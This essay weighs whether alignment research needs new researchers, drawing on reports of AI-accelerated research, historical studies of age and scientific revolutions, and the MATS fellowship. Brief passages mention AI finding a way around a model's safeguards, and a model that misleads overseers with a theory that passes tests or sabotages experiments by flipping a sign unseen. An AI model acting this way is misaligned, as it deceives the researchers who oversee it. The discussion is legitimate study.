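The first version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, ran to 17.4 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Riemann had already posed the question, so Claude did not have to find one. A proof of an old question can still introduce new concepts, but verifying that it is correct doesn't show whether it does. A computer can verify a 17-million-line proof well before any person understands it, and mathematicians have to read it to learn what ideas it contains.

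Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a plainer case. The conjecture held that if a rule uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and passes a certain simple test at every point, then another polynomial rule can undo it. The counterexample changed what mathematicians believe, but it answered a question they had already posed in terms they already had.

Alignment theorists have benefited from the same skills. Demski complained in 2025 about basic errors in AI proofs, but later reported that with Claude Opus 4.8 he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress", though he was still choosing the questions. AI systems have also done some basic safety research, such as devising a new way around a model's safeguards and writing a report on it that was only partly clear. This work is useful within an existing approach, but it is far from explaining what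 would make a superintelligence safe.

AI companies provide more systematic evidence from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's AI agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 35% when launching them. The figures don't come from a fixed set of tasks, and staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved.

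OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. These researchers evidently see AI as a substitute for many colleagues, at least for a while.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports what OpenAI's staff said about where the main ideas behind the models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Researchers in safety and in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, credited people with all of the ideas, although AI helped to carry them out. Researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage, had developed some solutions together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. This is the closest example here of AI supplying new concepts,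 and it comes from work on capabilities. Another pre-training researcher still thought he was better than AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI use, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Anthropic's researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder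 Sam McCandlish relays METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Outsiders can't see exactly what AI contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions partly on the grounds that explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. If AI had supplied an important new idea about training, the redacted evidence is the sort that would have revealed it.

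Google DeepMind gave a more modest account of its own pace in October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At the end of November, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the company, said in an interview that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities. The October account came with measurements and the interview did not, so it is the better guide to what had happened by then. The company's position may have changed between the two reports, since it released several models in those months.

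### Work that people can and cannot check

The organisers of AFFINE, a 2026 seminar on the theory of alignment, think this pattern will persist. They expect AI to keep improving faster at research inside an accepted framework than at the search for the framework itself, because inside a framework developers can tell good answers from bad ones and train AI to produce more of the good ones. They also point out that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work that you could not do yourself. Even with trustworthy AI systems, progress on alignment would then have to wait for people who understand the problem well enough to ask the right questions and recognise a good answer.

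METR's tests from November support the first part of this argument. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original tests, the length of task that models could complete had doubled every four months. METR has since added much longer tasks, and models are still improving exponentially at some work with checkable answers (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

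The same models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America also reports. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to the work Benson-Tilsen has in mind than proving theorems is. A good evaluation depends on knowing what is worth measuring, and his question about the nature of values is largely philosophical.

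Results from everyday research support the same conclusion. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents struggled with research judgement and experiment planning, and that work that looked finished could need substantial correction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice because people who need a mechanical test of success tend to choose clear-cut tasks. He thinks the gap between forecasts based on such benchmarks and AI's performance inside companies is widening.

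But AI is getting better at work that is hard to check. METR rated models from a year earlier as clearly below the bar at designing evaluations, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Its staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar can't have been very high. One year's change is also weak evidence about the next, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that AI will stay weak at this work for the decades a new human generation would take.

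The organisers' point about evaluation is the stronger of the two, because it would still apply if AI became excellent at conceptual work. The best answer is that people can often test a concept they could not have invented. Hardly anyone could have come up with general relativity, but astronomers could measure whether starlight bends near the sun. An account of what values are inside a neural network should likewise let researchers predict how a model will behave in untested situations, and change one value without disturbing the others. Researchers can discard an account that fails these tests, and have reason to trust one that keeps passing them even before they fully understand it. This turns part of the philosophical question into one that AI developers know how to check.

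Other methods help people judge more than they could unaided. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides and try to expose each other's errors, so the judge only has to follow the exchange. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing more capable systems had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

These tests are seriously limited because researchers can run them only on models that are safe enough to experiment with, and a theory that holds for those models may fail for a superintelligence. An AI that wanted to mislead its users could also propose a theory that passes every test they can run. Hubinger notes that a model could spoil an experiment just by flipping a sign, and its written reasoning might not reveal this. Garriga-Alonso expects developers to catch such a model because they would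 have plenty of time to examine it with earlier models they trust. That answer again depends on the induction, which works only if each model can check the next.

Even if the organisers are right about judgement, they have not shown that alignment needs a new generation. If AI produced most of the ideas, the field would need far fewer people, and they would need to be good at choosing questions and spotting mistakes. Some established researchers already are. The organisers could fairly reply that there are too few such researchers and that others will need training. But the trainees would have to be ready by the time AI can do the conceptual work, which on short timelines leaves a few years at most. That favours people who already know a good deal, whatever their age, over students starting from the beginning.

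## Evidence on whether new ideas wait for new scientists

Since the 1970s, researchers have used historical evidence to test whether people who already know a good deal can take up a new framework. Most of their studies concern whether people accept a new framework, which is the subject of Planck's principle. Fewer concern whether people can master or create one, which matters more to the alignment argument, so evidence against Planck isn't necessarily evidence against Soares.

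### How soon older scientists accepted new theories

*Planck's Principle* (1978), by the philosopher of biology David Hull with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, is the best-known early test. They took British scientists who were already adults when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and worked out when each of them accepted that species evolve. About three-quarters did so within ten years. Older scientists were a little slower, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance.

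The physician Howard Fischer, in *Max Planck on innovation and age*, describes a later study by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker (1995) that followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. The study found that age did not influence whether they accepted evolution. It and the earlier study cover the same decade of the same controversy, so together they are one historical case.

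Darwin's contemporaries accepted only part of his theory. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote in 1977 that Darwin persuaded the thinking world of evolution within a decade, but that natural selection, his explanation of how it happens, never became very popular in his lifetime. Most biologists accepted it only in the 1930s and 1940s. By then everyone who had argued about the *Origin* in 1859 was dead, which looks like Planck's principle at work. But Darwin also lacked a sound account of heredity. Biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in 1900 and then spent about thirty years reconciling it with natural selection. Soares could fairly cite this as a case where the conceptual work took decades. It is much harder to say whether the same people could have done it had they lived long enough.

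In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), Diamond ran a similar test on a smaller dispute. Cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history, divided economic historians in the 1960s and 1970s. Age was again only a weak factor in who accepted it. This test also measured only acceptance, since a historian could approve of the method without being able to use it.

Peter Messeri (1988) found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface consists of moving plates, sooner than younger ones did. One possible reason is that senior scientists with secure posts risk less by backing a theory that may turn out to be wrong than junior colleagues who still have to get hired.

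Geologists firmly rejected the idea that continents move in the 1920s and took about forty years to change their minds. The physicist James Trefil attributes the change to data. Magnetic measurements of the ocean floor began arriving in the mid-1960s, and geologists then switched in less than five years. The theory they accepted also differed from the one they had rejected. Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, had no workable account of what moved the continents, and some of his other claims were false. Many of his original opponents had retired by the 1960s, so their departure may have helped. But if training in the old view had been the main obstacle, the older geologists should have switched last.

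Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), summarizing this literature in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, write that tests have found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. One weakness of this evidence is that the best-known tests concern theories that were eventually accepted. Resistance to a good theory looks stubborn in hindsight, but scientists also helped their fields by resisting the many bad ones, and nobody has counted those scientists in the same way.

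### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Established scientists might accept a new idea readily and still hold a field back, because other people are reluctant to challenge them. Azoulay and colleagues, three economists, investigated this possibility by studying what happens to a small research area when its most eminent member dies. They looked at ordinary biomedical research rather than scientific revolutions.

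"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019) began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61, and about two-fifths died suddenly. On average they had published 138 papers.

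For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, the economists used an algorithm from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, to find other papers on closely related subjects. They treated each such cluster as a subfield. A subfield might have grown or shrunk even if its star had lived, so they built comparison subfields around papers by living stars of similar age. They chose papers that had appeared in the same journal and year as the dead star's paper, with a similar number of authors and citations.

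The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, died of cancer in 2003. The economists matched a paper on how yeast forms spores that he had published in *Science* in 1998 with ten others from the journal that year, including one on the hepatitis C virus by Alan Perelson, who had earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. They could then compare how the number of papers in each subfield changed after 2003. The whole sample included 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. The two groups were on similar paths before the deaths, which makes it more likely that the deaths caused the later difference.

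After a star died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the net effect was a rise of about 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both effects grew year by year, and by the fifth year the new papers fully made up for the lost ones. The 8.6% figure also appears in the earlier working paper of the same title (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015).

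The new papers were unusually good, judging by citations. The number of papers in the top 1% of all biomedical papers by eventual citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. The new papers addressed the subfield's main questions but drew on work from elsewhere. All the growth came from papers that cited nothing previously published in the subfield.

These papers came mostly from outsiders, meaning scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. Most of these entrants already had careers in other parts of biomedicine, and only about 1% of all the papers in these subfields came from scientists publishing for the first time. The entrants didn't publish more in total than before, so they had shifted their effort from other areas. They had grown up with different ideas, unlike the new generation Planck described, which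 grows up with the new idea. However, researchers who change direction usually produce work with lower impact.

The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by blocking their papers or grants. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals. The economists think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous expert, because the increase was largest where the star had been most eminent. They found no increase where relatively many of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, which suggests that collaborators could still keep outsiders away after the star was gone.

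Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, which fits Planck's picture badly. When older stars died, the change was small and hard to distinguish from zero, so the scientists whose presence mattered most were those still at their peak.

In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". That is a fair reading, but an 8.6% rise within a settled framework is modest. The outsiders' papers rarely overturned earlier work, and the study provides little evidence on how long it takes a field to get a new framework. It does show that a field can get new ideas within about five years by bringing in people who are already trained.

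### Age and original work

How new ideas are created is harder to study than how they are accepted, because new frameworks are rare and nobody agrees on how to measure originality. Fischer cites the philosopher K. Brad Wray (2003), who found that the scientists behind revolutionary discoveries had a mean age of 38 and that middle-aged scientists were more likely to make them than any other age group. Fischer adds that 38 was older than it sounds because European men born in 1900 could expect to live only to about 40, but that figure mostly reflects deaths in childhood, and a scientist of 38 could expect decades more. Even so, a mean age of 38 is older than Kuhn's "very young" suggests. It also doesn't show whether these scientists were new to their fields, the other half of Kuhn's remark.

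The largest studies use citations instead of biographies. In *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (2026), Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans found that scientists rely more on older ideas and references as their careers go on. Bao, Lu and Li (2026) report in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that this holds in every field and period and at every level of success. Cui and colleagues also found that scientists' papers tend to become less disruptive with age.

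"Disruptive" has a technical meaning here. The disruption index compares how later researchers cite a paper with how they cite the earlier work in its reference list. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite the references but not the paper. The index is then

D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

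The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 40 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both the new paper and the older work it built on, and 50 cite only the older work. The index is 0.3, which suggests that the new paper has begun to replace the older work. If 10 cited only the new paper and 40 cited both, the index would be −0.3, and the new paper would look like an addition to the older work.

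The disruption index captures something close to Kuhn's idea of one framework displacing another, but it is a poor guide to the kind of originality that alignment may need. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) analysed 41 million papers and found that new methods are more likely to score as disruptive than new theories are. A better laboratory technique replaces the old one, so people can stop citing it, whereas a new theory usually gives people new uses for earlier work, which they continue to cite. A new framework for alignment would presumably be mostly theory, so the index might rate it as unremarkable. If scientists tend to move from methods towards theory as they get older, their scores would also fall even if they were as original as ever.

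The index also cannot measure the influence of an idea that people use without citing it, which can happen to the most successful ideas. Hardly any physicist cites Newton for the laws of motion, because everyone takes them for granted. The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation.

Another common measure scores papers higher for citing unexpected combinations of sources. Li and colleagues found that this score tends to fall as disruption rises, so the two can't both measure originality in general. Their example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which founded the theory of computation. Its seven references were all to standard works of logic and mathematics, so it would look thoroughly conventional on this measure. Turing, who was 24 when the paper came out, had studied the existing framework closely enough to find what it left undefined.

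The results on ageing are believable as averages, but they don't show how much a new framework depends on young scientists. Even if scientists' habits narrow with age on average, a few people in their forties and fifties may still do the decisive work, and a few people are enough to produce the one good framework a field needs.

### Careers in the deep learning revolution

The closest modern parallel to a change of framework is machine learning's shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Alignment research draws on machine learning more than on any other field. Until 2012, most machine-learning researchers preferred statistical methods. Neural networks were decades old, but most researchers thought they needed too much computing power and lacked elegant theory. In 2012, a network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognising images, and the field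 soon reorganised around deep learning.

Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 people who had published at one of the two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. On average, they had been publishing for more than a decade when the revolution began. For each year up to 2022, the researchers used a language model to score how closely a person's new papers resembled their earlier ones, a measure they called persistence. They measured a paper's impact by how its citations ranked among papers from the same conference and year.

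Before 2013, how closely researchers stuck to their earlier work made no clear difference to the impact of their papers. After that, papers by more persistent researchers had less impact. A ten-point rise on the 100-point persistence scale was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in the citation ranking. The drop was close to zero until 2015, then grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. About a fifth of it arose because persistent researchers tended to work on topics that were going out of fashion.

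Persistent researchers also published more, which helps explain why so many of them did not change. Researchers with the most papers changed least, as did those in large, long-standing teams. The study also matched 926 pairs of similar researchers and labelled one of each pair persistent for the whole decade. The two groups differed in impact by only about one percentile point, which could have been due to chance, although this test was less sensitive.

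Age had no clear connection with impact. The study followed the same people as they grew older, so it can't easily separate the effect of ageing from changes in the field. But junior researchers were, if anything, more likely than senior ones to disappear from the two conferences after 2012. Having a productive line of work to protect seems to have slowed people down, and a 32-year-old can have one while a 55-year-old who has run out of ideas may not.

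Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing mastery, because it tracks what established researchers did after a new framework arrived. Everyone in the sample was already publishing before the deep learning revolution, so the study can't compare them with students who learned deep learning from the start, which is a large gap. It also measures change rather than skill, so someone who had worked on neural networks for years would count as persistent, despite having mastered the new framework before others did.

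The origin of AlexNet doesn't support a simple story about youth either. Two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, developed it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, who turned 65 in December 2012, the month they presented their paper at a conference. Hinton had defended neural networks since the 1970s and had helped develop much of the framework, but for most of that time he lacked enough data and fast enough hardware. As in geology, at least part of the wait was for better equipment rather than new people.

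### Quantum theory from 1900 to 1926

Quantum theory is the best historical case for the view that a new framework requires a new generation of scientists, and Soares names quantum physics as one of his examples. Its development took almost exactly 25 years, the same period as in his toy model. In December 1900 Planck, then 42, explained the light given off by hot objects by assuming that matter exchanges energy in small, fixed amounts, or quanta. In 1905 Albert Einstein, at 26, argued that light itself comes in quanta. Niels Bohr was 27 in 1913 when he explained the colours of light that hydrogen emits by allowing its electron only certain orbits. Arnold Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model in 1915 and 1916, aged 47.

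Physicists accepted the basic idea of Planck's quantum theory fairly quickly, without its opponents having to die first. By about 1911, most of the leading figures agreed that they could not do without quanta, and Planck lived until 1947.

But these physicists had a set of rules rather than a framework. They used Newton's mechanics to work out an electron's orbits, then added quantum conditions that ruled most of them out. This worked for hydrogen but failed for helium, the next simplest atom. By the early 1920s it was clear that something more basic was wrong. Six people did much of the work that replaced these rules in about a year.

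| Physicist | Age | Contribution in 1925–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pascual Jordan | 22 | Worked out the mathematics of Heisenberg's theory with Born |
| Werner Heisenberg | 23 | Dropped orbits and calculated only with quantities that experimenters can observe |
| Paul Dirac | 23 | Developed a more general version of Heisenberg's theory on his own |
| Wolfgang Pauli | 25 | Used the new theory to derive the spectrum of hydrogen |
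| Erwin Schrödinger | 38 | Found a wave equation that gives the same results by another route |
| Max Born | 42 | Recognised Heisenberg's calculations as matrix algebra; later read the waves as probabilities |

Four of the six were 25 or younger, and people at the time joked about *Knabenphysik*, or "boys' physics". Heisenberg and Pauli fit Soares's description well. Both had learned the half-finished theory as students of Sommerfeld and knew exactly where it broke down. Heisenberg began university in 1920 and published his breakthrough five years later. Dirac was also new to the subject in Kuhn's sense. He had first trained as an electrical engineer and had been doing physics research for only about two years.

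Born and Schrödinger don't fit this pattern, because they finished their doctorates in 1906 and 1910, before Bohr had proposed his model, and so had not trained from the start in even a rough version of the framework. Heisenberg had found a kind of multiplication in which the order of the two quantities matters, but he did not know that mathematicians already had a name for it. His older colleague Born recognized it because he had learned matrix algebra as a student some twenty years earlier.

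Schrödinger's work is the stronger evidence against the view that a new generation was necessary. He worked outside the group around Heisenberg and Born, and started from Louis de Broglie's suggestion that particles behave like waves. He published his equation about six months after Heisenberg's first paper, and soon showed that the two theories were mathematically equivalent. Most physicists found his version easier to use because it relied on the kind of equations they already knew. If none of the four young men had gone into physics, their colleagues would quite possibly still have had a working quantum mechanics by the end of 1926.

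The case for youth is stronger for mastering a new theory. Schrödinger never liked Born's reading of his wave function in terms of probabilities. Einstein, who had done as much as anyone to start quantum theory, spent the rest of his life arguing that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Both understood the theory, and their objections were often useful, but they contributed less to extending it over the next few years than Dirac, Heisenberg and Pauli did. They resemble the people Kuhn described who can follow a new framework without being at home in it. But Born was at home in it and was older than Schrödinger, so age alone did not determine who mastered the theory.

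The cause of the 25-year delay is also unclear. Physicists needed precise measurements of spectra, which arrived gradually, and a world war interrupted their work. They also had to develop Bohr's model far enough to learn that it could not be repaired. That last step supports Soares, since it is hard to see how they could have skipped it. But the students who took part needed only about five years of training, and the rest of the delay came from the problem itself. Training a new generation in 1905 would probably not have produced quantum mechanics in 1910.

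The scientists who developed plate tectonics were also a mixture of ages. Fred Vine was 24 when he and Drummond Matthews explained the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, and Dan McKenzie was 25 when he helped to work out how rigid plates move over a sphere. J. Tuzo Wilson, who had opposed continental drift for much of his career, was 56 when he introduced the idea of plates and explained the faults along which they slide past one another. Plate tectonics and quantum theory show that older scientists can create frameworks, but cases like these are easy to pick to suit an argument and cannot give a reliable figure for how often older scientists do so.

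### From established fields to alignment

Alignment has few famous elders who might deter outsiders, because hardly anyone worked on it before the 2000s. If the field has grown by about 20% a year, as *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates, and few people have left, then about half of its researchers have joined in the past four years. A field growing this fast gets a new generation without the old one having to retire. If new people were all that alignment lacked, it should already be making quick progress on its basic concepts, but Benson-Tilsen says it isn't.

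His explanation, that newcomers absorb the assumptions of the people who hire and teach them, would apply to a field of any age. The biomedical evidence is somewhat encouraging. In subfields with a more varied literature, papers by outsiders rose by about 22% after a star scientist's death, compared with about 7% in more uniform subfields, though the difference could be due to chance. Alignment researchers disagree widely, which should make it easier for an outsider to introduce new ideas.

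Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results too widely. They expect fields where people work alone or in very small groups to change more easily than biomedicine, and much theoretical alignment research is done this way. They also note that a young field may benefit from having someone in control, because shared assumptions let people build on one another's work. The early researchers of electricity whom Kuhn described had no shared assumptions and kept starting again. Alignment may be held back more by a lack of leaders whom most of the field would follow than by stubborn leaders.

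Young researchers may also have less of an advantage in such a field. The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton argued in 1972 that the young do best where knowledge is highly codified, meaning that it fits into a compact theory that a student can learn in a few years. Heisenberg could reach the frontier of atomic physics at 23 because Sommerfeld could teach it to him. In less codified fields, newcomers have to absorb many loosely connected facts and arguments before they can judge what matters, so experience should count for more. Alignment is now much closer to the less codified kind. If someone found a good framework and wrote it down, the advantage would shift towards the young, but finding that framework is the hardest step and would have to come first.

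Entrenched researchers can also come from machine learning, which is now a large, established field with famous leaders. Many people who work on alignment trained there and took from it their methods, standards of evidence and sense of a good result. Someone who has published a successful series of papers on training or testing language models would have to give up a productive line of work to adopt a new theory of what values are, much as deep learning required of the researchers Bao and colleagues studied. Those researchers were slow to switch even though anyone could check AlexNet's public results. A new framework for alignment might have no such results at first, and then even people with nothing to protect would have little reason to switch.

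## Accelerated training

Even if someone found a better framework for alignment tomorrow, the field would still need people who could work in it, and a doctorate takes four to six years. Several programmes try to provide much of the same training in between a month and a little over a year. They cover newcomers' costs and bring them together with researchers already in the field, in the hope that they will learn those researchers' working habits.

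MATS, the best known of these programmes, concentrates on speeding up people's development as researchers rather than on persuading them to join the field. Its co-director Ryan Kidd says this is because producing a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and the process often requires an apprenticeship, since a small group of mentors has unwritten knowledge.

Short programmes mainly shorten the third stage of the lead time, training. In the earlier invented example, where the four stages took 10, 4, 5 and 6 years, cutting training from five years to one would reduce the total from 25 years to 21. If the first framework turns out to be wrong and a second cohort has to replace it, the field trains people twice, so the total falls from 44 years to 36. A programme can also shorten the second stage if its participants teach one another before anyone has written a textbook. But the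 search for a framework still takes ten years unless the people the programme trains find one sooner.

### MATS from application to extension

MATS, which stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, has run since late 2021. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. According to MATS, a language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and language models then graded the rest against written criteria. For the empirical track, which covers experimental work, MATS combined the grades into one score:

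score = 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*

*R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical execution and *S* for soft skills. *T* is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics makes up 7% of the total. MATS multiplied *R* by 1, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the projects they wanted to join. An excellent researcher from a distant field could therefore lose 20 points out of 100 before any mentor saw the application.

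The top 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 received offers, roughly one in eighteen of all applicants. These weights are sensible for finding people who will run good experiments within twelve weeks, but less suited to finding the inventors of new frameworks Kuhn described, who are "very new" to the field. However, MATS also has a theory track.

Each fellow joins a mentor's group, and the fellow and mentor usually settle on a project in the first few weeks. MATS also assigns every fellow a research manager, who checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls (MATS, 2026). Fellows have to pass two milestones. The first has usually been a research plan, and the second is a poster presented to other AI safety researchers at a symposium. Fellows in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Those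 in winter 2027 get $6,400 a month, and technical fellows get up to $16,000 a month for computing.

After the twelve weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the milestones, and it expects those who stay to work largely independently. About 75% of fellows continue, and the extension accounts for about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. Someone who completes both parts has trained for nine to fifteen months, so judging MATS as a twelve-week course is a little unfair.

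Comparing those months with a whole doctorate is also a little misleading, because many fellows have already done years of study elsewhere. MATS reported that of the 63 people in its winter 2023–24 cohort, 10% had a doctorate, 17% had a master's degree as their highest qualification, and 48% were studying for a degree.

### What the outcome figures count

According to its announcement for summer 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows, who had co-written more than 150 papers. About 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded an organisation in the field. A post a few weeks later reported that MATS had supported over 500 researchers.

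Christopher Clay, who counted from outside the programs, found a similar result. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he looked at 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 80% were still in AI safety. He had no formal definition of an AI safety job and judged by eye, with some help from AI tools. He could also include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it.

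Neither figure shows what the fellowships caused, because a programme that accepts one applicant in eighteen picks people who were likely to do well anyway. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done otherwise, allowing more than one answer, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. In the 2026 selection process, applicants just above and just below the cut at about 600 had nearly the same scores. Following both groups for a few years would measure the value of getting through better than any survey of alumni.

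MATS acknowledges weaknesses in its survey from the third quarter of 2025. Only 123 people answered, successful alumni were more likely to respond, and respondents judged for themselves how MATS had affected them. Better research skills were the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, but three career benefits together had 75: a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skill. A good reference can get someone hired a year earlier, which shortens the wait for their work, but it doesn't improve the quality of their ideas.

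An earlier survey, from 2024, comes closer to measuring the time saved. MATS received responses from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. MATS reports that 10% thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These savings are useful for a career but small compared with the decades that the alignment argument is about.

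All of these figures measure employment, publication or speed. Suppose a fellowship trained a hundred capable experimenters a year, all of whom found jobs in AI safety but none of whom ever had a new basic concept. It would score 100% on the main measure, which would be reasonable if today's methods are enough. But if alignment needs a new framework, the fellowship could get the same score without any progress being made on one.

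### The shortage of mentors

In late 2025, MATS sent John Teichman to interview 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman presents the results as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

The interviewees had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, so junior researchers struggle to get the experience that would make them senior. Because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision, employers also trust a recommendation from a colleague they know over interviews or publications.

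Mentor availability also limits the size of MATS. Each cohort now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, up from 63 fellows with 20 mentors in winter 2023–24. From autumn 2026, MATS runs three cohorts a year, which adds places but also requires more mentoring.

The interviewees said that a three-month project is often too short to tell whether someone is truly independent or only works well under close supervision. Some still wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let an organisation try out four or five times as many people. Four weeks may be enough to learn whether someone fits into a team, but it is too short to learn whether they can choose a good problem. That takes research taste, which the report calls perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate.

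Most technical organisations still prefer what MATS calls Iterators, who quickly carry out experiments on an existing agenda. But a majority expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine work. According to the report, the field might already gain more from people who set agendas than from more people to follow them.

That is a forecast about hiring, and employers may not act on it. When a reader asked how well the equivalent 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked, though he thought its categories were still sound. If the forecast is right, employers will soon most want people whose main strength is the hardest to show in a three-month project.

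### How Feynman diagrams spread after 1948

Apprenticeship can work quickly when there is a clear technique to pass on. The historian David Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) traces how American physicists learned a new way to calculate with quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces. Physicists had worked on the theory since before the Second World War, but it was hard to use because all except the simplest calculations gave infinity, and the number of separate terms soon ran into the hundreds.

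Richard Feynman's diagrams dealt with the second problem and helped with the first. Each diagram shows one way particles can interact, and fixed rules turn each line and junction into part of a formula. A physicist draws every diagram up to a chosen level of complexity, converts them into formulas and adds up the results. More complicated diagrams contribute less, so the first few levels give a good approximation.

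When Feynman presented the method to 28 theorists in spring 1948, nobody seemed able to follow it. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting. Even Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague and a world expert on the theory, needed repeated coaching.

The method spread through Freeman Dyson, a young English mathematician turned physicist. In 1948 he talked at length with Feynman and with Julian Schwinger, who had solved the problem of the infinities in another way. Dyson proved the two approaches were equivalent and wrote the instructions Feynman had left out. That autumn he moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where J. Robert Oppenheimer had just increased the number of postdoctoral theorists by 60%, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020). The new offices were unfinished, so Dyson and eleven other junior theorists spent much of the term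 in one room, where he taught them the diagrams and organised joint calculations.

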